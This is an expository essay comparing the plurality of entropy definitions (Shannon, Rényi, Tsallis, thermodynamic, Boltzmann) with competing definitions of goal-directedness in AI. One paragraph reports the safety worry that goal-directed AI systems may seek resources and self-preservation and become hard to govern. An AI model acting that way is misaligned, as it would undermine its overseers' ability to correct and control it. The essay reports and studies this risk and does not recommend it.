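# Does the plurality of entropies justify a plurality of definitions of goal-directedness?

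## Why entropy is offered as a model for defining goal-directedness

Entropy is a quantity used in physics, information theory and several other fields, most often to express how uncertain or spread out something is. A system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about a particular outcome, as a mouse does when it heads for cheese. Both entropy and goal-directedness have several definitions, which can give different answers about the same case. Few people find this troubling for entropy, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worry more about it for goal-directedness. Some of them take the lack of an agreed definition as a sign that nobody yet understands goal-directedness. The comparison with entropy is one way to argue against that conclusion.

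### Entropy and probability distributions

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes of a process and gives each one a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. A fair coin has the distribution (1/2, 1/2). Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, wanted a number for how uncertain a person is before learning the outcome. His answer, the Shannon entropy, is

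H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome. The quantity −log₂ pᵢ grows as an outcome becomes less likely, so it works as a measure of surprise, and the formula averages the surprise over all the outcomes. Each side of a fair coin carries a surprise of 1, which gives the coin an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.88 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, since there is nothing to find out. The meaning of the outcomes makes no difference: a toss that decides a war has the same entropy as a toss that decides who serves first at tennis.

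Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, set out five conditions that lead to this formula. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, add up over independent messages, rise with the number of equally likely outcomes, stay the same however a choice is divided into stages, and equal one bit for two equally likely outcomes. Only one function meets all five conditions. Without the condition about stages, other functions also qualify, including the Rényi entropies, a family whose members differ only in a number called the order. Some entropies contain no probabilities, such as the oldest, the entropy of classical thermodynamics, which is defined using heat and temperature.

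### Policies, utility functions and causal models

Definitions of goal-directedness draw on three further ideas, all of which appear in a small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

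The mouse's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the mouse might move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, wherever the cheese is. A policy is therefore a set of probability distributions, one for each situation, which makes the comparison with entropy more appealing than it first seems.

A utility function scores outcomes by how well they meet a supposed goal. Here it might give +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so a mouse with the 0.8 policy scores 0.6 on average. The goal is only supposed because the function is an observer's hypothesis, and the mouse need not have anything like it in its head.

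A causal model is a graph of variables, with arrows for direct influence and probabilities that govern each variable. In the example, arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's movement, and from both of these to whether the mouse eats. The arrows are needed to predict what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, because the joint distribution of the three variables doesn't determine this. If an observer sees the 0.8 mouse go left, the chance that it finds cheese is 0.8, because the mouse usually goes left when the cheese is there. If an experimenter instead pushes the mouse left without checking where the cheese is, the chance falls to 0.5, because the cheese is on that side only half the time.

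### What a definition is supposed to do

A system can produce an outcome without pursuing it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is very effective at reducing the flow of water, but nobody thinks it is trying to do so. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, because it would probably charge another price if its customers reacted differently. A good definition of goal-directedness should count the firm as goal-directed but not the rock.

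Utility functions alone cannot distinguish goal-directed systems from others, because they are too flexible. For any behaviour, one can write a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour and zero to any other, so even a rock counts as a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues note that any proposed measure needs a way to avoid this trivial result. They avoid it by scoring a system against variables that exclude its own actions. Another remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions.

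AI safety researchers have a practical interest in goal-directedness. Kenton and colleagues warn that a system which pursues a goal competently may do harm in conditions its designers never anticipated, and that systems with very different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation as means to those goals. The abstract of *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* adds that systems which hold to preferred states across many contexts can become hard to predict and govern. A measure would let developers track how goal-directed a given model has become. *Why Agent Foundations?* describes researchers who want more than a measure. They expect no substantive progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, until someone answers basic questions such as what it means for a part of the world to optimise. Their aim leads more naturally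 to a demand for one correct definition, since developers who only want a warning of danger could make do with several imperfect definitions.

There is still no agreed method for attributing goals to a system (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). Their experiment suggests why. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square on grids drawn in text. It chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, perhaps because it was less able to find the best route rather than because its goal had weakened. They also placed a key on some grids where no door needed opening. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. From the moves alone, it would be hard to tell whether the model had a second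 goal or had made a mistake.

### Behavioural, interventional and internal definitions

Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations of agents, including Richard Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directed systems. Ngo distinguishes behavioural definitions, which treat a system as a black box from inputs to outputs, from cognitive definitions, which depend on the structure of the system's reasoning. He prefers cognitive definitions, mainly because real systems try and fail. A poor chess player may want to win as much as a champion does, and the player's thinking is better evidence of this than the moves are. Ngo's account names six traits: self-awareness, planning, concern for consequences, large scale, coherence and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree, so a system can have a lot of one and very little of another.

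Cognitive definitions, in Ngo's sense, are internal definitions, which depend on a system's internal states or mechanism. They can classify a system differently from behavioural definitions, and this is easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve goals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses two kinds of simple abstract machine, the first with a single possible next step at each point and the second with several. A machine of the first kind can emulate one of the second. It then belongs to the second kind by its behaviour and the first by its construction, though nothing about what the machine is remains unexplained.

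Ngo's contrast has no separate place for the definition that Kenton and colleagues propose, on which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This is an interventional definition. To apply it one need not open the system up, but a record of what the system has done so far is not enough either. Someone has to change the consequences of its actions, let it find out, and compare the new policy with the old. The rock fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is behavioural: it rates how well the hypothesis that a system optimises a given utility function predicts its policy. (The "entropy" in the name refers to a step in constructing the prediction and has no bearing on the analogy.)

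A literature review by Adam Shimi and co-authors (2021), to which Kenton and colleagues refer their readers, found only partial agreement among earlier writers. It drew five tests from their work: not every utility function should count as a goal; talk of goals should help to explain and predict the system; the system should adapt when its environment changes; it should take account of long-term effects; and it should move efficiently towards its goal. The reviewers found no one who disputed the test about adaptation. The test about long-term effects came almost entirely from writers on AI alignment and has no special standing elsewhere. The reviewers found a plain conflict over internal search, in which a system compares possible plans by some score. Writers who define goal-directedness by structure usually require it, while those who define it by behaviour do not. The reviewers saw no way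 to make either concept include the other without rejecting half the literature.

### The argument from entropy

A defender of this untidy collection of definitions can appeal to entropy. The argument below is one to test, since none of the writers named so far makes it.

1. Entropy has many definitions that are not equivalent.
2. The plurality of entropies is orderly, and so it gives no reason to call the concept confused.
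3. Goal-directedness is plural in the same way.
4. Therefore the plurality of its definitions is no sign of confusion either.

The conclusion is a form of conceptual pluralism, the view that several non-equivalent definitions of a concept can all be legitimate. The opening premise is secure. Frigg and Werndl write that entropy is "defined differently in different contexts", and they find different notions of it even within a single field. The premise about order is more demanding than it sounds, because people had to work out the order among entropies. Frigg and Werndl note that the thermodynamic and information-theoretic entropies seem at first to have nothing to do with each other, and they connect the two only through a third entropy, from the statistical mechanics of J. Willard Gibbs.

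The third premise remains to be examined, particularly the words "in the same way". The most similar published argument, in the online essay *We are confused about agency*, compares agency to biological life rather than to entropy. Life takes many forms through many mechanisms but obeys common principles such as evolution and common limits from thermodynamics. The essay argues that agency may well be "relatively intricate and multi-faceted" rather than confusing, and states about 65 per cent confidence that "confused" is the wrong description.

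Two objections from the essay's readers also bear on entropy. One reader pointed out that biologists before Darwin had a large and useful literature too, but lacked the idea that made sense of it. The author replied that present knowledge of agency is probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted to not knowing the history well enough to be sure. The objection still counts against any argument that a field's concepts are sound because the field is rich. Another reader held that a proper theory of agents with limited computing power should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limit is raised. The author answered that a clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition does not prove such a theory exists. A similar result holds for entropy, since the Rényi entropy approaches the Shannon entropy as its order approaches 1. A defender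 of the analogy would want to point to comparable results about goal-directedness.

### The objection, and three questions

The Shannon entropy and the Rényi entropies of the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time can all be calculated from the same two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. They differ in how much weight they give to likely outcomes. Definitions of goal-directedness require different information about the mouse. MEG requires its policy and a model of its surroundings. The definition in *Discovering Agents* requires information about how the policy changes when the consequences of moving change, and an internal definition requires information about what goes on in the mouse's brain. In general, the data used for one definition aren't enough to work out the verdict of another, unless some theorem supplies what is missing. The objection to the third premise is that entropies share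 an input and are connected by theorems, whereas definitions of goal-directedness may lack both and so might define different properties under one name.

As it stands, the objection exaggerates how much the entropies have in common. Not all of them take a probability distribution as input, since thermodynamic entropy does not. An imperfect analogy between entropy and goal-directedness also does not prove that goal-directedness is a confused concept. If the third premise fails, pluralists lose this defence, but their conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

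Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they hold that no measure of goal-directedness is objective and that each captures only the fit between a system and the framework an observer brings to it. But measures of entropy can depend on a framework too. Frigg and Werndl note that the Shannon entropy of a continuous quantity changes with the coordinates used to describe it, although differences between such entropies do not. This dependence causes few problems because mathematicians know exactly what it affects.

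To test the analogy, one has to keep apart three questions that the phrase "in the same way" runs together.

Two definitions can differ in their input object, which is the kind of mathematical thing a definition applies to, such as a probability distribution, a policy or a causal model. Definitions with different input objects need different information about a system, so one may be usable where the other is not.

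Two definitions may differ only in a parameter, which is a number or setting that changes within one formula while the input object stays the same. The order of a Rényi entropy is a parameter. Sharing an input is not enough to show that only a parameter varies, since two unrelated formulas can both take a policy.

Do linking theorems exist? A linking theorem is a proved result that relates the values or classifications given by two definitions under stated conditions. The route from thermodynamics to information theory suggests that such a theorem can hold between definitions with different input objects, so linking theorems may exist even if the answer to the question about inputs is no. The conditions matter as much as the result, because a theorem that holds only for ideal systems may not apply to the mouse.

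## How the Rényi entropies form one family

The Rényi entropies are the best evidence that the many kinds of entropy are systematically related. They all take a probability distribution as input, but theorems connect them more closely than this shared input does.

### Shannon's axioms

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived his entropy formula from three conditions. Uncertainty must vary continuously with the probabilities, it must grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and the uncertainty of a choice made in two steps must be the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the steps.

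The condition about successive choices is called the branching axiom, and Shannon illustrated it with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same probabilities result from tossing a fair coin and then, on tails only, choosing between the last two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty. The second choice carries 0.918 bits but happens only half the time, so it contributes 0.459. The Shannon formula gives the same total, 1.459 bits, when applied directly to the three outcomes.

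Shannon proved that only functions of the form −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit, meet all three conditions. But he thought the proof mattered less than what could be done with the definition. He wrote that the theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification of the definition would lie in its implications, by which he meant results about compressing and transmitting messages.

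The branching axiom is also the most debatable of the three. Gour and Tomamichel (2020), in *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles*, see no evident reason why every meaningful measure of uncertainty should obey it. The axiom requires averaging over branches in proportion to their probability, but someone protecting a secret may care more about the branch where the secret is easiest to guess.

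### Replacing the ordinary average

Alfréd Rényi's *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961) replaces branching with a weaker condition, additivity, which requires the entropy of two independent experiments taken together to be the sum of their entropies. Branching implies additivity, but many additive formulas don't satisfy branching.

Rényi's derivation starts with a single outcome. He allowed incomplete distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than one, as when the result of an experiment sometimes goes unobserved. A single probability p then counts as a distribution, with an entropy h(p). Additivity requires that h(pq) = h(p) + h(q). If h is also continuous and h(1/2) = 1, the only solution is h(p) = −log₂ p, the measure of surprise that Shannon's formula averages over all outcomes.

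The next step is to combine the surprises of the different outcomes into one number. Shannon's entropy uses the ordinary weighted average. Rényi allowed a generalised mean: pick a continuous function g that always rises or always falls, apply it to each surprise, take the weighted average, and then undo g. With g(x) = x this is the ordinary average again. With g(x) = 2^((1−α)x), where α is positive and different from 1, each term pᵢ · g(−log₂ pᵢ) simplifies to pᵢ^α, and undoing g gives

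H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · log₂ Σ pᵢ^α

This is the Rényi entropy of order α.

Additivity explains the choice of an exponential function. Adding an independent experiment with eight equally likely outcomes raises every surprise by 3 bits, so additivity requires the mean to rise by 3 bits too. Ordinary and exponential means behave this way, but most others don't. With g(x) = x², for example, two equally weighted surprises of 1 and 3 bits have a mean of √5, or about 2.24 bits. Raising both surprises by 1 bit gives a mean of √10, or about 3.16 bits, which is a rise of only 0.93 bits.

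Rényi proved that only linear and exponential functions are admissible for divergences, a related class of measures that compare two distributions. His proof relies on choosing the weights and the values separately. This is impossible for an entropy, because the probability of an outcome fixes both its weight and its surprise, and Rényi left open which functions are admissible there. He also noticed that his formula is not the only additive one, since a weighted mixture of Rényi entropies of several orders is additive as well.

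### What each order measures

The order is the exponent to which the formula raises each probability. A high power makes small probabilities negligible beside the largest, while a power close to zero makes all possible outcomes count almost equally. The formula is undefined at order 1, where it divides by zero, and at infinity, so mathematicians define those cases as limits. The entropies of four orders have their own names, and the table gives their values for the distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

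| Order | Name | Formula | Value in bits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hartley entropy | log₂ of the number of possible outcomes | 1.585 | How many labels does one need to cover every possible outcome? |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 1.5 | How far can one compress a long record of outcomes? |
| 2 | Collision entropy | −log₂ Σ pᵢ² | 1.415 | How often do two independent draws match? |
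| ∞ | Min-entropy | −log₂ of the largest probability | 1 | How often does the best single guess succeed? |

One can check most of these values directly. There are three possible outcomes, and log₂ 3 is 1.585. Writing the most likely outcome as 0 and the others as 10 and 11 takes 1.5 binary digits per outcome on average. Two independent draws match with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, and −log₂(3/8) is 1.415. The best guess is right half the time, and −log₂(1/2) is 1.

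The entropy never rises as the order rises. It stays constant only when all possible outcomes are equally likely, in which case every order gives the logarithm of their number. Ecologists use the same family to count species. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of species. If three species make up 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of a population, this number is 3 at order 0, 2.83 at order 1, 2.67 at order 2 and 2 at order ∞. An ecologist who wants rare species to count in full will choose a low order.

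The choice of order can have serious consequences. Imagine that half the users of a website share one password and the rest choose at random from 2⁴⁰ others. The Shannon entropy of a user's password is 21 bits. The min-entropy is only 1 bit, because a thief who tries the common password gets into half the accounts. This is why cryptographers rely on the min-entropy. But a company storing a long list of these passwords would want to know the Shannon entropy, since it determines how much space the list needs.

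### Changes of scale

Some entropies outside the Rényi family differ from it only in scale. The Tsallis entropy, which physicists use for systems with long-range interactions, is

S_α = (Σ pᵢ^α − 1) / (1 − α)

At order 2 it is the probability that two independent draws differ, or 5/8 for the distribution in the table. Both formulas depend on the probabilities only through Σ pᵢ^α, so either entropy is enough to calculate the other:

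H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · log₂(1 + (1 − α) S_α)

*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) notes that, when the order is fixed, each of the two measures is a monotonic function of the other, so they rank any two distributions the same way by uncertainty. This is the simplest kind of linking theorem, and it holds for every distribution.

The difference in scale still matters when one combines systems. A fair coin has a Tsallis entropy of 1/2 at order 2, but two independent fair coins together have 3/4, because the entropy of the pair is the sum of the separate entropies plus (1 − α) times their product. Gour and Tomamichel require an entropy to be additive, so by their definition the Tsallis entropy is generally not one. Physicists who use it disagree with them only about the word, not about any of the values.

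Korbel also describes the Sharma–Mittal entropy, which has two parameters and includes the Rényi and Tsallis entropies as limiting cases. One parameter is the order, and the other changes how the entropies of independent systems combine. At a given order, changing this second parameter does not change how the entropy ranks distributions by uncertainty.

The Burg entropy, Σ ln pᵢ, is also a function of a probability distribution, but no choice of order turns the Rényi formula into it. It falls without limit as any probability approaches zero, so adding a very unlikely outcome to the list can change it by a large amount, while barely changing a Rényi entropy of positive order. The Burg entropy is useful for estimating the frequencies present in a signal.

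### When the orders disagree

Even within the Rényi family, entropies of different orders can rank the same two distributions differently. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy at every order. A four-way draw with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has 1.357 bits at order 1 but 0.943 bits at order 2, so it is more uncertain than the coin at order 1 and less uncertain at order 2. The ranking reverses at an order of about 1.8.

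Which of the two distributions is more uncertain depends on the task, even though the distributions themselves are not in dispute. A long record of the draws takes more space than a record of as many coin tosses, but a single draw is easier to guess, with a success rate of 70 per cent against 50.

For many pairs of distributions, though, the task makes no difference. This is guaranteed when one distribution majorizes the other, meaning that its running total is never the lower of the two when the probabilities of each are added from largest to smallest. The running totals are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for the four-way draw and 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for the coin. The draw's total is higher at the first step but lower at the second, so neither distribution majorizes the other.

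Gour and Tomamichel take a practical meaning for majorization from a theorem by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. One distribution majorizes another exactly when random relabelling can turn the first into the second. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and after each toss someone secretly swaps the labels "heads" and "tails" with probability 1/4. The reported result is then heads with probability 0.6. Losing track of the swaps cannot make anyone more certain of the result, so a measure of uncertainty ought not to fall under random relabelling.

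The Rényi entropies all pass this test. *Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* (2026) uses the fact that if one distribution majorizes another, its entropy is no greater than the other's at any order from 0 to ∞. At orders strictly between 0 and ∞, its entropy is smaller unless the distributions are the same up to relabelling. At order 0 or ∞, the two entropies can be equal. For instance, a fair coin majorizes (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), but both have a min-entropy (order ∞) of 1 bit because their largest probabilities are equal.

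The same work proves a limit on disagreements over distributions that majorization leaves unranked. For any two distributions, there is a least-mixed distribution that both majorize. For the coin and the four-way draw, it is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). Its entropy is at least as large as either original's, and the theorem states that it never exceeds the sum of the two. This holds at every order, even though the ranking of the coin and the draw depends on the order.

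Majorization is sufficient for all the orders to agree, but it isn't necessary. Take (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The running totals cross, since the first distribution leads by 0.5 to 0.4 and then trails by 0.75 to 0.8. Yet the first has less entropy at every order:

| Distribution | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.585 | 1.5 | 1.415 | 1 |
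| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 1.722 | 1.556 | 1.322 |

The pattern also holds at every order in between, which can be shown by combining each distribution with an independent coin that has probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The first combination majorizes the second, so its entropy is no higher at any order. By additivity, the coin adds the same entropy to both, so subtracting it leaves the ranking unchanged. Gour and Tomamichel call this relation between the original distributions trumping.

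Repetition can also close the gap. Rubboli, Haapasalo and Tomamichel (2026), in *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies*, use a theorem about copies, meaning independent draws from the same distribution. If one distribution has strictly less entropy than another at every order from 0 to ∞, then a large enough number of copies of the first majorizes the same number of copies of the second. The example above needs three copies. Conversely, if some number of copies of one distribution majorizes the same number of copies of another, then no order ranks the single copies the other way, because the Rényi entropies are additive. Apart from a small exception for ties, agreement among the orders is therefore equivalent to majorization after enough repetitions.

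### Two kinds of limit

People mean two different things when they say that Rényi entropies converge to the Shannon entropy. One is that the Rényi entropy of a fixed distribution approaches its Shannon entropy as the order α approaches 1. The Rényi entropy is log₂ Σ pᵢ^α divided by 1 − α. Both approach zero, and the ratio of their rates of change is the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Rényi took this as one reason to regard his quantities as entropies.

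The limit alone is a weak reason to treat the Rényi entropies as one family. It shows that the formula is continuous at order 1, but unrelated formulas can have the same property. For example, the Shannon entropy plus (α − 1) times the number of letters in the outcomes' names also approaches the Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. Likewise, a continuous path between two definitions of goal-directedness would be a weak reason to group them unless the points along it measured something of interest.

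The other limit concerns the number of independent copies and is much more informative. Consider a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Its entropy is 1 bit at order 0, 0.469 bits at order 1 and 0.152 bits at order ∞. If it is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 2^(−152), but in practice it will never occur. Almost every sequence that occurs has roughly 100 tails, and each sequence with exactly 100 tails has a probability of about 2^(−469). Shannon proved in general that, once sequences are long enough, all but a negligible share of the probability belongs to sequences whose surprise per symbol is close to the Shannon entropy. Information theorists call this asymptotic equipartition, because these sequences have roughly equal probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

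The gaps between the Rényi entropies per toss stay the same as the number of tosses grows. Because the entropies are additive, n tosses have exactly n times the entropy of one toss at every order, and dividing by n gives back 0.152 bits at order ∞ and 1 bit at order 0. The min-entropy depends on the all-heads sequence even when that sequence is very improbable, and the order-0 entropy counts all 2ⁿ sequences, including the all-tails one.

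The remedy, called smoothing, is to ignore a small probability ε, such as 1 per cent. *A Fully Quantum Asymptotic Equipartition Property* (2008) describes the idea informally. For the min-entropy, one discards the most probable sequences, up to a total probability of ε, and calculates the entropy from the rest. For the max-entropy, which is closely related to order 0, one discards the least probable sequences instead. *Soft Guessing Under Log-Loss Distortion Allowing Errors* (2023) gives a general definition due to Renner and Wolf, in which one lowers the probabilities to make Σ pᵢ^α as small as possible while keeping their sum at least 1 − ε. This raises the entropy at orders above 1 and lowers it at orders below 1, so the entropies at the two ends of the family move towards each other.

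With ε at 1 per cent, the biased coin's smoothed min-entropy is about 0.40 bits per toss after 1,000 tosses, and its smoothed order-0 entropy is about 0.53. After 100,000 tosses the figures are about 0.46 and 0.48, and both approach the coin's Shannon entropy of 0.469 as the number of tosses grows. *Universally composable privacy amplification against quantum adversaries* states the general result that, for many independent and identically distributed pieces, the smoothed Rényi entropy of any order asymptotically equals the Shannon entropy.

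There are also guarantees for a finite number of copies. *On the randomness of independent experiments* proves bounds that depend only on the number of tosses, the number of possible outcomes and ε. For a coin and an ε of 1 per cent, the smoothed min-entropy is at most about 0.27 bits per toss below the Shannon entropy after 1,000 tosses, and 0.027 bits after 100,000. The same margins limit how far the smoothed max-entropy can rise above it. Writers use "max-entropy" for different orders, however. *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015) gives 0.85 bits as the max-entropy of a source with a Shannon entropy of 0.72 and a min-entropy of 0.32. These are the values for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, if max-entropy means order 1/2. At order 0, the coin's max-entropy would be 1 bit.

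The limit in the order does help prove the limit in the number of copies. For any order α above 1, the smoothed min-entropy is at least H_α minus an error term of log₂(1/ε) / (α − 1). With n copies, the error per copy is n times smaller, so it vanishes as n grows and leaves H_α as a lower bound. This works for every α above 1, so letting α then approach 1 gives the Shannon entropy. The steps must follow this sequence because, as *A Fully Quantum Asymptotic Equipartition Property* points out, setting α to 1 at the start makes the error term infinite.

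Equipartition also has conditions. Shannon proved it for ergodic sources, in which every long sequence has the same statistical properties, apart from a set of sequences with probability zero. He contrasted these with mixed sources. For example, suppose someone picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin, each with probability 1/2, and then keeps tossing that coin forever. The Shannon entropy per toss approaches 0.5 bits, but this describes neither possible kind of record, since the two-headed coin gives 0 bits per toss and the fair coin gives 1. With an ε of 1 per cent, the smoothed min-entropy per toss approaches 0 as the number of tosses grows, while the smoothed order-0 entropy per toss approaches 1, so the two don't converge to the same value.

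### Which entropies are possible

Rényi derived his family of entropies by choosing a particular kind of average. Gour and Tomamichel found that step hard to justify from information theory, so they asked what follows without it. They call a function of probability distributions an entropy if it never decreases under random relabelling, is additive for independent experiments, and equals 1 bit for a fair coin. Adding or removing impossible outcomes must not change its value. These conditions don't include a Rényi order or a rule for averaging.

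These conditions still constrain an entropy a good deal. Gour and Tomamichel proved that any entropy that meets them lies between the min-entropy and the Hartley entropy. For the distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), that means between 1 and 1.585 bits. Any such entropy is also continuous wherever all the probabilities are above zero, although continuity is not one of the conditions. Gour and Tomamichel left open whether every such entropy is a weighted average of Rényi entropies.

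The answer is yes, and much of the proof comes from work on divergences. The Rényi divergence of order α between distributions p and q is

D_α = (1 / (α − 1)) · log₂ Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence of p from q measures how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. If q gives n outcomes equal probability, the Rényi entropy of p is log₂ n minus this divergence, so entropy measures how close p is to uniform. Gour and Tomamichel's main theorem establishes a one-to-one correspondence of this kind between all entropies that meet their conditions and the matching divergences that are continuous in q.

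*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) classifies the divergences that are additive, never increase when one processes the data, and are finite for bounded pairs, meaning pairs of distributions whose probability ratios stay between two positive limits. On bounded pairs, every such divergence is an integral of Rényi divergences, a weighted sum that may run over a continuous range of orders. The integral includes the divergence of p from q and that of q from p, each with its own weights. Orders of 1/2 and above are enough, because a divergence of lower order in one direction is a multiple of one of higher order in the other.

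An experiment is meant to tell a person which of two states the world is in. For every positive order, Mu and colleagues construct a decision problem in which a higher Rényi divergence of that order means a higher expected payoff from seeing the result. They then prove that if one experiment has higher divergences than another at all positive orders and in both directions, large samples from the first are more useful in every decision problem. This holds for bounded experiments, provided that the two do not share their strongest possible evidence for either state. Mu and colleagues give a counterexample for the excluded case.

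Rubboli and colleagues set out the corresponding result for entropies. Suppose distribution P has strictly less entropy than Q at every Rényi order. Then many copies of P majorize as many copies of Q, so any entropy that meets the conditions is no higher for the copies of P than for the copies of Q. By additivity, dividing by the number of copies gives the same ordering for P and Q themselves. If P and Q tie at some orders, adding one fair coin to many copies of Q breaks the ties, and the coin's single bit becomes negligible when divided by a large number of copies. So if no Rényi entropy is higher for P than for Q, no entropy that meets the conditions is either. A standard theorem of functional analysis then yields the weighted average.

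The result shows that, in general, admissible entropies differ in the weights they give to the orders, rather than in a single order. For example, the average of the Shannon entropy and the min-entropy meets every condition. It gives 1.25 bits for (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and about 0.31 bits for the 0.9 coin. A single Rényi entropy would need an order of about 4.5 to match the first value and about 1.8 to match the second. The average is therefore not itself a Rényi entropy, although it is built from two of them.

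The theorem unifies the Rényi entropies more strongly than a common formula does, because anyone who accepts its conditions arrives at these entropies without having to favor them beforehand. But the conditions exclude some quantities that scientists use. The Tsallis entropy is not additive, and the Burg entropy is not finite when an outcome is impossible. A comparable theorem about goal-directedness would need conditions that people accept before they settle on a measure.

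The family also becomes more complicated when the input is a joint distribution of two variables. A conditional entropy takes this input and measures the uncertainty that remains about one variable after an observer has seen the other. Rubboli and colleagues proved that every conditional entropy meeting similar conditions is a weighted combination of basic ones, or a limit of such combinations. Each basic one is specified by weights over the orders and a number, t, which controls how to average over what the observer might see. Suppose the observer learns the answer half the time and is otherwise left with two equally likely answers. The ordinary average gives 0.5 bits. With t at −1 and all the weight on order ∞, the result is 0.415 bits, which corresponds to the observer's 3/4 chance of guessing correctly.

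## Entropies that do not take a probability distribution

The Rényi entropies all start from a probability distribution, but several other entropies do not. Frigg and Werndl discuss the first four in the table below. Kolmogorov complexity is not usually called an entropy, but it measures information in bits, and theorems relate it to the Shannon entropy.

| Quantity | Input object | Does the input include probabilities? |
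|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic entropy | An equilibrium state of a physical system | No |
| Boltzmann entropy | A large-scale description of a system, with a count of the detailed arrangements that fit it | Not necessarily |
| Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy | A rule that moves a system from state to state, with probabilities that the rule preserves | Yes |
| Topological entropy | A continuous rule on a space with a notion of distance | No |
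| Kolmogorov complexity | A single string of symbols | No |

### Heat and Boltzmann's count

A gas is in equilibrium when its temperature, pressure and volume have definite values that no longer change. The thermodynamic entropy compares two equilibrium states, A and B:

S(B) − S(A) = ∫ dQ / T

Here dQ is the heat that enters the gas at each small step from A to B, and T is the temperature at that step. The steps must form a reversible path, which is one that tiny changes in outside conditions could reverse. All reversible paths between A and B give the same total, so the entropy difference depends only on the two states. Frigg and Werndl add that this entropy has no intuitive interpretation as disorder or randomness, although people often describe it that way.

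Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason derived the same quantity without using heat or temperature. As Korbel explains, they start from an ordering of equilibrium states, in which B is accessible from A if some process can turn A into B with no net effect on the surroundings except mechanical work. If the ordering meets six conditions and any two states are comparable, then there is an additive entropy such that a change is possible exactly when it does not lower this entropy. For states out of equilibrium, a unique entropy need not exist, and physicists may have to use a lower and an upper entropy instead.

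Boltzmann's entropy applies to a macrostate, which describes a system by a few large-scale quantities such as temperature and density. A microstate gives the position and momentum of every molecule. If W microstates fit the macrostate, the entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is a constant that sets the unit.

The two entropies agree in a simple case. Suppose n molecules of gas fill the left half of an insulated box, and someone removes the wall in the middle so that the gas spreads out. No heat enters, but the thermodynamic entropy still rises, because one calculates the change along a reversible path between the same two states. For an ideal gas, whose molecules do not interact, the rise is nk ln 2. Boltzmann's count gives the same answer. Each molecule has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, and k ln W rises by k ln 2ⁿ, which is nk ln 2. According to Frigg and Werndl, the two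 entropies of an ideal gas in equilibrium match up to an additive constant, but whether they also match for interacting particles is an open question.

To get from Boltzmann's count to the Shannon entropy, Korbel uses dice. Five throws of a die can come out in 6⁵ = 7,776 ordered sequences. Suppose the result is 4, 2, 6, 2, 5. The histogram records only that 2 came up twice and 4, 5 and 6 once each, and 5!/2! = 60 sequences share it. In general, the number of sequences of n throws in which outcome i occurs nᵢ times is

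W = n! / (n₁! n₂! … )

Stirling's approximation replaces ln x! with x ln x − x when x is large. Since the nᵢ add up to n, this gives

ln W ≈ n ln n − Σ nᵢ ln nᵢ = −n Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ = nᵢ/n is the proportion of throws with outcome i. The logarithm of the count, per throw, is therefore close to the Shannon entropy of the proportions.

Five throws are too few for a good approximation. The proportions 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5 have a Shannon entropy of 1.92 bits, but log₂ 60 divided by 5 is only 1.18. With the same proportions, the count gives 1.76 bits per throw for 50 throws and 1.90 for 500. By 5,000 throws, it differs from the Shannon entropy by less than 0.01 bits.

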